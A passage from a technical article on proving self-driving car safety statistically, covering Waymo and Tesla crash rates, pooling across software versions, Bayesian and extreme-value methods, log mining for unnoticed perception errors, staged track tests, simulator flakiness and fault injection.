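Large improvements are also much easier to prove than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. If Waymo's death rate is really 80% below the 2013 human rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of proving that its rate is lower. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the beginning of 2028.

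Tesla's supervised fleet has driven much further. In the 12 months covered by its October 2026 report, cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles in North America and had 1,579 major collisions, in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, according to Tesla Mag. That is one major collision every 6 million miles, with a margin of error of only about 5% because there were so many collisions. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before it.

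A driver who grabs the wheel in time can prevent a collision, so a rate of one major collision every 6 million miles measures the car and the driver together, however many miles go into it. Leaving aside crashes caused by other people, the software alone might cause a major collision every 100,000 miles, with drivers preventing 59 out of 60. Or it might cause one every million miles, with drivers preventing five out of six. Both produce the same overall rate, but without a driver the first system would be ten times as dangerous.

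Tesla's unsupervised record is much shorter. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026, and that Tesla said there had been no notable incidents. The zero-failure bound for that distance is one incident every 127,000 miles. Human drivers in the RAND analysis had a reported crash every 526,000 miles, so Tesla's record was compatible with a rate four times the human one, if "notable incident" means roughly the same as a reported crash. The robotaxis have driven several million more miles since then, and the bound will have improved if those miles were also incident-free. In its European submission, Tesla similarly claims no collisions due to FSD's performance in more than 793,000 test miles, counting only engineering drives.

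### When miles are not alike

Failures tend to cluster. If a car mishandles one badly marked junction, a tester who passes it three times may record three interventions with the same cause. If AMCI's 75 interventions came in 25 such groups of three, the interval for the intervention rate would widen from one every 11 to 17 miles to one every 9 to 21 miles.

Clustering makes the calculation less accurate when a test misses the conditions that cause the failures. Suppose a system never fails in clear weather but fails once every 500 miles in fog. A company that tests it for 300,000 miles in a dry summer will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of one failure every 100,000 miles. In a winter with fog on 5% of the miles, the system will fail once every 10,000 miles, which is ten times the upper bound. If 5% of the test miles had been foggy, the company would have seen about 30 failures.

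Where the miles are driven also matters. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which it adjusts to the districts its cars serve, is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so a crash-free mile there is probably stronger evidence than one in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found large differences between cities. Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher, although the sample was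 small. Someone deciding whether to allow Waymo in a new city would learn little from the overall figure without knowing which of these four cities the new one most resembled.

Speed also limits how far the results apply. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo did not operate on highways in the study, so its record can't show how often it would make a split-second error at 65 mph.

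Testers can reduce these problems by counting miles and failures separately for each condition, then weighting the failure rates by how often owners or passengers will meet each condition. But the upper bound on the failure rate in fog then depends only on the miles driven in fog. A tester with 15,000 failure-free miles in fog can claim only that failures in fog are rarer than one in 5,000 miles, even if the whole test covered 300,000 miles.

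Missed failures weaken the bound too. If a test driver notices only half of the failures, a test with no recorded failures gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Old miles and new software

A software update may change the failure rate. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires reliability tests to use the software version that the claim covers, with some road testing for every version. Such strictness seems excessive for a new menu colour, but an engineer who retrains an end-to-end network can't easily tell which of its driving behaviours have changed. Mangiamele said that the unpredictable changes AMCI saw between FSD versions would make the system's performance nearly impossible to assess in a certification program.

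Combining old and new miles can hide a serious setback. In an invented example, a company wants to show that failures happen less than once every 500,000 miles.

| Software | Miles | Failures | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18 million | 18 | 1,000,000 |
| New version | 2 million | 10 | 200,000 |
| Both together | 20 million | 28 | 714,000 |

The combined record meets the target, since even the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is one every 521,000 miles. But the cars now on the road fail five times as often as before. If the new version only just met the target, it would fail four times in 2 million miles on average, and the chance of ten or more failures would be less than 1%. This is strong evidence of a setback, which the company would miss if it looked only at the total.

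Waymo's published crash rates pool miles driven on different software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that researchers have long pooled data, for example to study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it gives much weaker evidence about the latest release, which Waymo evaluates separately before putting it on the road.

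Frequent updates limit how much test miles can prove about any single release. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month. At 50 million miles a quarter, each release would drive about 17 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on the release's death rate would be one death every 5.6 million miles, about 16 times the human rate in RAND's analysis.

Tesla's totals have the same problem. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the distance per major collision with FSD as 5.1 million miles in November 2025. By October 2026, it had risen to 6 million. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the earlier figure is based on 715 collisions and the later one on 1,579. But each figure combines different versions of FSD, and the drivers and roads may have changed as FSD gained subscribers.

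### Using earlier evidence without trusting it fully

Discarding all the old miles would waste evidence if an update changed very little. Engineers also have evidence from simulation, track tests and design inspections, which the zero-failure bound does not include. Bayesian inference can combine these sources. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the road test, and then shifts probability towards the rates that would make the test result most likely.

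Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when a test has few or no failures, the choice of prior can have a large effect on the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. This method requires an assessor to specify much less. They might state only that they are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

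Suppose the claim is that the car is no worse than human drivers. The least favourable prior gives a 90% probability that the car only just meets the 100-fold goal, and a 10% probability that its death rate is just above the human rate. The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because the dangerous car would have been more likely to cause one. With p as the human death rate and ε as the goal:

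9 × e^((p − ε)n) = 19, so n = ln(19 / 9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. "Confidence" has a different meaning in each figure, since only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding goal, but knows about the new one only through an uncertain comparison.

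Confidence of 99% would be hard to justify for FSD, because AMCI found setbacks in version 12.5.3 and Roth found them in version 14.3.2. A developer with a long record of updates that caused no setbacks would have a better case for claiming it.

Even when the software stays the same, evidence from earlier driving conditions may count for little in new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car meets its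 target, and more winter driving adds almost nothing.

The obvious objection is that the required mileage depends mostly on the assessor's prior confidence. If the assessor in the first example starts with 10% confidence in the 100-fold goal instead of 90%, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to 476 million. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same clean record is enough purely because they started with different beliefs. A company that wants to deploy its cars will be tempted to choose a higher starting confidence.

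The effect is even stronger after a death. With 90% initial confidence that the car meets the goal, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles, far more than the 435 million in the simple Poisson calculation. The formula allows for the possibility that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so a single death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible death rate at one per quadrillion miles. Changing it to one per trillion would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles, although both rates are too low for any road test to distinguish.

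Zhao and colleagues reply that other Bayesian methods also depend on a prior, and often hide unjustified optimism in a convenient formula. With their method, the assessor must at least state the belief and defend it. They suggest that the 90% confidence could come from a separate safety system that is simple enough for engineers to verify and can stop the car when the main software makes a mistake. Waymo's validation layer might support this argument, but the same confidence would be much harder to justify for a single end-to-end network with no independent check on its path.

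Poor records can make the calculation unreliable even when the prior is sound. Salako and Muhammad studied software that checks a driving plan and decides whether to intervene. It can fail by braking for nothing or by letting a dangerous plan through, but a log may record both as "failure". They found that an assessor using such a log can be dangerously optimistic even with assumptions that seem cautious. To separate the two kinds of failure, someone has to review the recorded drive and work out what the software should have done at each decision, including the many where the test driver noticed nothing wrong.

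## Searching driving logs for failures nobody noticed

Driving software that updates its plan 20 times a second makes 72,000 plans an hour. That is too many to review by hand, so engineers write programs to pick out the few moments worth checking. Some of those moments contain errors that a test driver could not have noticed. For example, when the software loses track of a cyclist for a few updates, the car's motion may hardly change, but the log still contains the bad plan.

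Other errors change how the car moves but cause no harm because nobody is in the way. A test driver may not see a problem when the car pulls out half a second too early onto an almost empty road. An engineer who finds that moment in the log can fix the fault before the car repeats the error in heavy traffic.

### Hard braking and abrupt steering

The simplest search uses the car's movement. The car records continuously and saves the seconds before and after its deceleration or sideways acceleration passes a threshold. Google's researchers used 3 m/s² for hard braking in a study of ordinary drivers, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google Research presents a new research establishing Hard-braking events (HBEs) as indicators* (2026). California's new reporting rule uses 5 m/s². A lower threshold catches milder errors, but also many ordinary stops at traffic lights.

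These triggers can catch the start of a swerve, which a person could easily overlook. An accelerometer measures the sideways acceleration almost immediately, even if the software cancels the swerve before anyone is alarmed.

Movement triggers are much worse at finding objects the software missed. *Failing to Learn* (2017), an early paper on automatically searching for perception errors, points out that test drivers easily notice phantom objects because the car often stops or swerves for them. When the software misses a real cyclist, the car carries on smoothly, and if the cyclist brakes in time, nothing sets off the trigger.

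Engineers can also write rules that check the software's internal data, for example by flagging a car that appears and disappears in successive frames. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues found it hard to write such rules by hand and to decide how serious each breach was. Their program, Fixy, learns the normal range of sizes and speeds from existing labels and ranks possible errors for a human auditor. It found up to 75% of the errors in the recordings they searched, and its flags were up to twice as likely to be right as those from handwritten rules. They tested it mainly on labels drawn by hired annotators, so these figures don't show how many errors it would find in live driving software.

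### Running new software silently

Engineers can install new software in a car and let it plan without controlling anything. It receives the same sensor data as the active driver, which may be a person or the current software, and a program flags the moments when the two disagree. For example, the program might flag a moment when the new software's plan would have put the car more than a metre from where it actually was two seconds later. Tesla calls this "shadow mode", while some of the research cited in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) calls it "silent testing".

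Silent comparison suits split-second failures because nobody has to react to them. If the silent software plans to swerve for only a fifth of a second before dropping the plan, the car stays in its lane and the engineers still have a record of the plan.

There can be too many flags for people to review. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day, with one disagreement every 10 miles, would produce 3 million clips a day. If one person can judge 200 clips a day, the company would need 15,000 reviewers, so it would have to rank the clips and discard most of them.

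A disagreement also doesn't show which driver was wrong. When a person speeds up to beat an amber light and the software plans to stop, the software is probably right. Two versions of the software trained on much the same data may make the same mistake, such as driving towards a pedestrian whom neither has detected. An attentive human driver is a better check on that kind of error.

The comparison can miss slow errors because each silent plan starts from where the active driver has put the car. Suppose the new software has a bias that would pull the car 5 centimetres to the left every second. Over a two-second plan, the difference is 10 centimetres, far below the one-metre threshold. If the software were driving and did not correct the bias, the car would be a metre too far left after 20 seconds.

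### Re-labelling a drive with hindsight

Live software has to locate objects using only the sensor data received so far. A program that processes the recording afterwards can also use later frames and take as long as it needs. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan collection of recorded drives, reports that labels made this way are far more accurate than live ones.

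A car's software might lose track of a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second when a van hides her, then start a new track 0.8 seconds later. The new track begins 3.2 metres beyond the end of the first, where she would be if she had kept riding at the same speed. A program with the whole recording can therefore join the two tracks, as the method in *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (2023) does. Engineers can then compare the joined track with what the car tracked live and find the 0.8 seconds when the planner had no track of the cyclist. At 30 mph, the car would have covered almost 11 metres in that time.

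Engineers can also use hindsight to measure how late the software detected something. The method in *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) extends each track backwards from the first detection. It extends tracks of more than 100 frames to the start of the recording and shorter ones by 20 frames, which is two seconds at ten frames a second. If the extended track shows that a pedestrian was in plain view for a second before the live system detected her, engineers can look for the cause.

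Most gaps in detection are harmless, so engineers have to decide which ones to examine. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. The car could avoid a collision even when its software detected the vehicle ahead in only a small share of the frames, as long as each gap was short. Ten missed frames in a row therefore deserve more attention than ten scattered ones.

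The object's position matters too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a common detection score penalizes missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. It proposes ranking missed objects by how hard the car would have to brake once it detected them.

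Some gaps are unavoidable. If the van hid the cyclist completely, no software could have detected her, although it could have kept a record that she was there. The program can also make its own mistakes, such as joining the tracks of two different cyclists after a long gap.

### Replaying old drives on new software

Once engineers have found a failure, they can run every later version on the same recording to check whether the failure has returned. They can also run a new version on years of old drives to look for failures in conditions that version has never driven in. Unlike counterfactual replay, this search does not need to start from a takeover.

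Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss when such replays can count as statistical evidence. One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for nothing. Before it does so, the software must falsely predict a collision and then decide to act on the prediction:

needless braking per mile = false predictions per mile × share that lead to braking

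If the software makes a false prediction every 100 miles and brakes for one in 1,000 of them, it will brake needlessly once every 100,000 miles. A fairly short road test can measure how often false predictions occur. Estimating the share that lead to braking takes many more examples, which old recordings can supply.

This works only if the new software makes the same mix of false predictions on the old recordings as it would on the road. A new camera could change that mix, and Betschinske and colleagues leave open how a company would prove that it hadn't. As with counterfactual replay, old recordings are better for checking the software's first response than for checking what would have happened next.

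### Measuring how close a near miss was

Engineers still need to know how dangerous each clip found by these searches was. They use surrogate measures, which count or grade frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, in place of rare crashes. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) defines the main ones. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking the car can manage, so at 1 the car must brake as hard as it can.

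The table applies them to a car approaching a stationary van, assuming that the car can brake at 7 m/s². The required braking is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.

| Measure | 10 m/s (22 mph), 20 metres away | 20 m/s (45 mph), 40 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time headway | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Required braking | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
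| Brake threat number | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The time to collision is the same in both cases, but the faster car has to brake twice as hard. Time to collision also misses tailgating. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 15 metres apart, the gap isn't closing, so no collision is predicted, even though the headway is only half a second.

At junctions, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car reaches that spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Calculating it requires only the recorded movements, not a prediction. Predictions can greatly change the number of failures found. In Åsljung's simulations of cars cutting in, a measure that assumed constant acceleration gave a failure count four times as high as one calculated afterwards from the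 actual movements.

### From near misses to a crash rate

A count of near misses doesn't give a crash rate, because nobody knows in advance what share of them would have ended in a crash. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any yet recorded will occur. Civil engineers can use it to estimate how often the sea will overtop a wall, based on records of lower water levels. Similarly, it can be used to estimate how often cars will crash, based on records of near misses.

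In the version that Åsljung prefers for continuous driving data, the engineer keeps every peak above a threshold u and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to those peaks. The share of them that would reach a value x is:

S(x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far the peaks typically exceed the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly the extreme values become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

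In an invented example, a fleet drives 100,000 miles without a crash. The brake threat number exceeds 0.5 in 200 encounters, by an average of 0.08. An engineer wants to know how often the number would reach 1.

| ξ | Near misses that would reach 1 | Estimated miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 4,400 | 2.2 million |
| 0 | 1 in 520 | 259,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 195 | 98,000 |

The zero-failure bound for the same 100,000 miles is one collision every 33,000 miles, so near misses can support a stronger claim. But if the best estimate of ξ is zero, its standard error with 200 near misses is about 0.07, so the data can't rule out any of the three rows, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

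Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested the method on 250,000 kilometres (155,000 miles) of human driving. Using near misses alone, they estimated a rear-end collision rate that was reasonable compared with crash statistics. With no collisions in that distance, the zero-failure bound would only limit the rate to one every 52,000 miles, about ten times the human rate for reported crashes in the RAND analysis.

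The result depended on which near misses the researchers included. When they fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average. The researchers thought this was plausible because the drivers were trained testers, but a poor fit could also explain it. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson found that the choice of measure also had a significant effect on the conclusions. Åsljung favours the brake threat number.

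In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by a formal optimisation method and estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals.

Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a split-second failure may have a separate cause and no milder version. Suppose the fleet in the middle row of the table also fails to recognise an overturned lorry once every 100,000 miles and drives straight into it. The true rate would be one collision every 72,000 miles, but the estimate from the 200 ordinary near misses would still be one every 259,000.

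### Whether near misses follow crash risk

A surrogate measure helps only if it changes with crash risk. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Lagging to Leading* with hard braking by drivers using Google's Android Auto. They compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One San Francisco Bay Area freeway merge with more than 80 crashes had over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways.

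The link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia. If the study used natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results were statistically significant, but 1.4% is too small to help much in predicting crashes. The braking data were much more recent than most of the crash data, so the comparison mainly reflects lasting features of the roads.

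Smaller studies also link hard braking to crash risk. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes research at eight junctions with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) found that harsh braking could give early signs of higher risk on New Jersey highways.

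These studies compare places, whereas a developer wants to know whether a new version of its software is more dangerous than the old one on the same roads. Counting hard braking could give the wrong answer. If an update makes the software miss more pedestrians, the car will brake hard for them less often, so the count will fall even though the car has become more dangerous. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a surrogate should have similar causes to the crashes it stands for, as well as a strong correlation with them, and a correlation between roads doesn't establish that the causes are similar.

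*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical about near misses in general. It argues that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers don't agree on a threshold for danger. It considers near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. It adds that extreme value theory doesn't solve this problem, because the theory's assumptions about the most extreme events are hard to verify.

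Tests of extreme value theory against real crashes have had mixed results. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites research in which the theory predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. But *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a study of freeway lane changes in which the theory's predictions differed considerably from the observed number of crashes.

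Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead. *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* (Morando, 2025) found that a rear-end crash with adaptive cruise control was extremely unlikely in normal car-following, but still more likely than with the human drivers in the same track experiment, who had been unusually cautious. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including extreme value analysis, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

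### Objects that are missing from the log

Measuring a near miss requires the position of the other road user, which a car's log usually takes from the software under test. If the software never detects a pedestrian and the car passes half a metre from her, the log contains no gap to measure and looks the same as if the road had been empty.

A late detection is easier to find. If a pedestrian first appears in the log with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, either she has just stepped into view or the software detected her late. A low time to collision at first detection is therefore a useful trigger for human review.

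Engineers need a second source of information to find objects the software never detected. *Failing to Learn* compared the images from two cameras and followed objects over time to find misses automatically. Åsljung says checking for missed objects would take a dependable reference sensor or something similar. A company that uses only cameras could fit lidar to a few of its cars and compare the two sets of detections.

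The reference sensor, like the second person in a test car, helps only if it doesn't fail at the same moments as the live system. If half of the live system's misses happen in fog that also blinds the reference sensor, the company will find at most half of the misses and underestimate the miss rate.

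## Making rare failures happen more often in staged tests and simulation

A driving log contains only situations a car has already encountered. Engineers can stage rarer ones on a closed track or in a simulator, as often as they like, to see how the software handles them. They then have to use the failures they see to estimate the failure rate on real roads.

### Staging the same hazard many times

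At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, Liu and colleagues put a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a real car can drive over without damage. In five tests, the dummy car turned left in front of a Tesla running FSD version 12.5.5 at 20 mph, and in five others, the dummy child crossed in front of it outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten tests.

The researchers wanted to show that the method works on a real car. Ten passes are weak evidence about failures that occur only sometimes. Unless the testers repeated each case, software with a one-in-four chance of failing each test would pass all ten about 6% of the time.

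If the software fails in a share p of the runs, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a failure occurs once in 100 runs, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At three minutes a run, that is about 15 hours of track time. For rare failures, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, where p is the chance of failure on each run, as with the zero-failure bound. The imaginary junction where the car pulls out on one approach in 160 would therefore take about 480 runs, with small changes in light and position between them.

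The Tesla runs were part of the Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues called the Driver Licensing Test when they first described it in 2025. It covers 14 driving skills. For each skill, the researchers take realistic speeds and distances from recorded human driving (11,701 cut-ins, for one skill) and grade the test cases by how hard the car must brake. High-risk cases demand harder braking than 99% of the human drivers used. The researchers leave out cases that need no reaction or that no driver could survive. They run each remaining case three times, and a single collision fails the car on that skill.

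Liu and colleagues applied the full test in simulation to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and it passed on 6 of the 14 skills. It got through all 150 runs in which a pedestrian used a crosswalk, but collided in 78 of the 99 runs in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A few staged runs would expose a weakness like that, which resembles the one behind the Tempe crash. Failures in left turns across oncoming traffic were harder to catch. Only 7 of 273 runs ended in a collision, so someone who staged 20 such turns would have had about a 60% chance of seeing none.

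Three runs per case reliably expose only frequent failures. If the software fails a case once in 100 runs, three runs will miss the failure 97% of the time. For three runs to have a 95% chance of exposing a failure, the software has to fail the case at least 63% of the time.

### Whether one pass covers similar cases

Liu and colleagues need so few runs because they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass cases with slightly different speeds and distances. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. Their 95% confidence in a pass depends on such assumptions.

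In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested the related assumption that a driving system that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. They simulated merges, lane changes and junctions with eight open driving systems, then made each case easier by moving the other vehicles further away. All four end-to-end systems sometimes passed a hard case and then failed an easier one. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the scenario types where they occurred. Among the four modular systems, only Apollo, Baidu's open-source system, did the same, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases.

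Apollo also braked inconsistently from the same speed. In one run, it braked from 30 metres per second and stopped safely before an obstacle. When it started a second run at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed in the first. A tester might reasonably have skipped the second run after seeing the first.

These are research systems, and a commercial one may behave more consistently, but testers can't assume that it does. The results for end-to-end systems are a reason to spread test runs across both easy and hard cases. Li and colleagues also warn that a car can pass by luck. If two cars approach a merge at the same speed and would collide only if their distances from it differ by less than 10 metres, a car that ignores the other will pass most randomly arranged tests. The researchers recommend arranging each test so that the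 car has to change its speed to avoid a crash.

### When reruns give different results

Repeating a scenario in a simulator is much cheaper than repeating it on a track, but the result can change for reasons unrelated to the traffic. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo. In 16 runs, the car stopped safely behind a vehicle waiting at a red light. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from the wrong lane and hit the vehicle. Across 6,158 scenarios, they found 187 in which collisions happened in some runs but not others.

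Apollo's planning program always gave the same output for the same input. But its input varied because other programs delivered their messages at slightly different times, so it sometimes used an older position for the car ahead.

This makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Software that avoids the collision in 80% of runs will pass five in a row about a third of the time, even if the engineers have fixed nothing. They would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Huai and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the messages during a failed run and reconstructing the exact input that the planner received. With the reconstructed inputs, they could reproduce the faulty plans behind 658 collisions every time.

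The simulator itself can also make results vary between identical runs. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the same scenarios repeatedly with the same driving software. In CARLA, a detailed simulator that runs on a game engine, 43.6% of the scenarios sometimes passed and sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 out of 1,000 did. The researchers used different driving software in each simulator, so the comparison isn't exact. Game engines do many calculations in parallel to save time, and the order in which these finish can change the result.

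An engineer who sees one crash in 100 reruns has to find out whether the driving software or the simulator caused it. Some variation between runs is useful because real traffic never repeats exactly. It is better to add this variation on purpose, with a recorded random seed (the number that starts the random sequence), so engineers can rerun the crash.

According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), developers can do little about tests whose results change between runs except discard them. This is dangerous when looking for rare failures, because a developer would discard a scenario that fails once in 100 runs as unreliable.

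### Injecting faults into perception

Engineers can use fault injection to delete a cyclist from the software's list of objects for half a second, rather than waiting for the software to lose track of one. They can also add a car that isn't there, shift an object's position or delay the information. A pure end-to-end network has no list to edit, so engineers would have to remove the cyclist from the camera images.

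*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fault on a simulated car that had to cross a street through a line of five vehicles with right of way. The simulation was run 9,661 times with injected faults and 8,695 times without them, and collisions occurred in about 1% of the runs without faults. The table compares the odds of a collision with and without injected faults, where the odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

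| Injected fault | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes missing | 5.2 times as high |
| A region 40 to 60 degrees wide is blocked out | 4.9 times |
| All vehicles appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (possibly chance) |

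The averages combine very different effects. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating it left had no clear effect. Tampering with the first vehicle in the line raised the odds sixfold, but tampering with the third lowered them. The results are specific to this junction and simple planner, so an engineer couldn't use the table's ranking for a different car.

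The delays provide the best evidence on duration. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not clearly change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. The crossing vehicles travelled at up to 15 metres per second, so with the shorter delay they were at most 4.4 metres, or about one car length, from where the software placed them. The longer delay doubled that maximum error.

Nascimento and colleagues also compared intermittent faults, which could switch on or off every 14.5 milliseconds, with faults that lasted for the whole run. Intermittent faults raised the odds of a collision 2.3 times and lasting ones 3.9 times. This comparison understates the danger of lasting faults because, on average, more than 80% of the runs in the "lasting" group had no fault. The researchers set the probability of a fault at between 1% and 50%, and for lasting faults they decided only once, at the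 start of each run, whether there would be a fault. If the fault-free runs crashed as rarely as the unmodified ones, roughly one in five or six of the runs with a lasting fault must have ended in a collision.

Neither setting resembles a typical split-second lapse, in which an object disappears for half a second and then returns. Even when a vehicle had a 50% chance of vanishing at each update, the chance of it staying missing for 14 updates in a row, or 0.2 seconds, was about one in 16,000.

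The study's other main result, that faults brought the cars closer together, is hard to interpret. The smallest distance between the cars fell by 1.6 metres even at a fault probability of 1%, when nearly all the information was correct, and by only 1.8 metres at 50%. Something besides the faults may have differed between the runs with faults and the runs without them.

A more direct experiment would vary the length of the lapse and the moment when it begins. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph and can brake at 7 m/s², so it needs about 13 metres to stop. A pedestrian standing in the road comes into view 25 metres ahead, and the engineer deletes her from the list, starting with the first frame. If she reappears within 0.9 seconds, the car can still stop in time. If she had come into view at 15 metres, the longest harmless lapse would be 0.16 seconds. Engineers can repeat this for many distances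 and speeds to learn which lapses matter, then search the driving logs for them.

### Importance sampling

Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but it doesn't give a crash rate, because the engineers choose how often the fault occurs. Plain simulation of realistic traffic can give a crash rate, but almost every run is uneventful. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two of the researchers behind the Michigan tests, called this the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 paper.

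If each run has a probability p of ending in a crash, an estimate of p from n runs has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, which means about 100 million runs when p is one in a million.

Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then give each crash a weight that corrects for the change:

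estimated crash probability = (1/n) × sum of the weights of the runs that crashed

weight of a run = its probability in real traffic / its probability in the simulation

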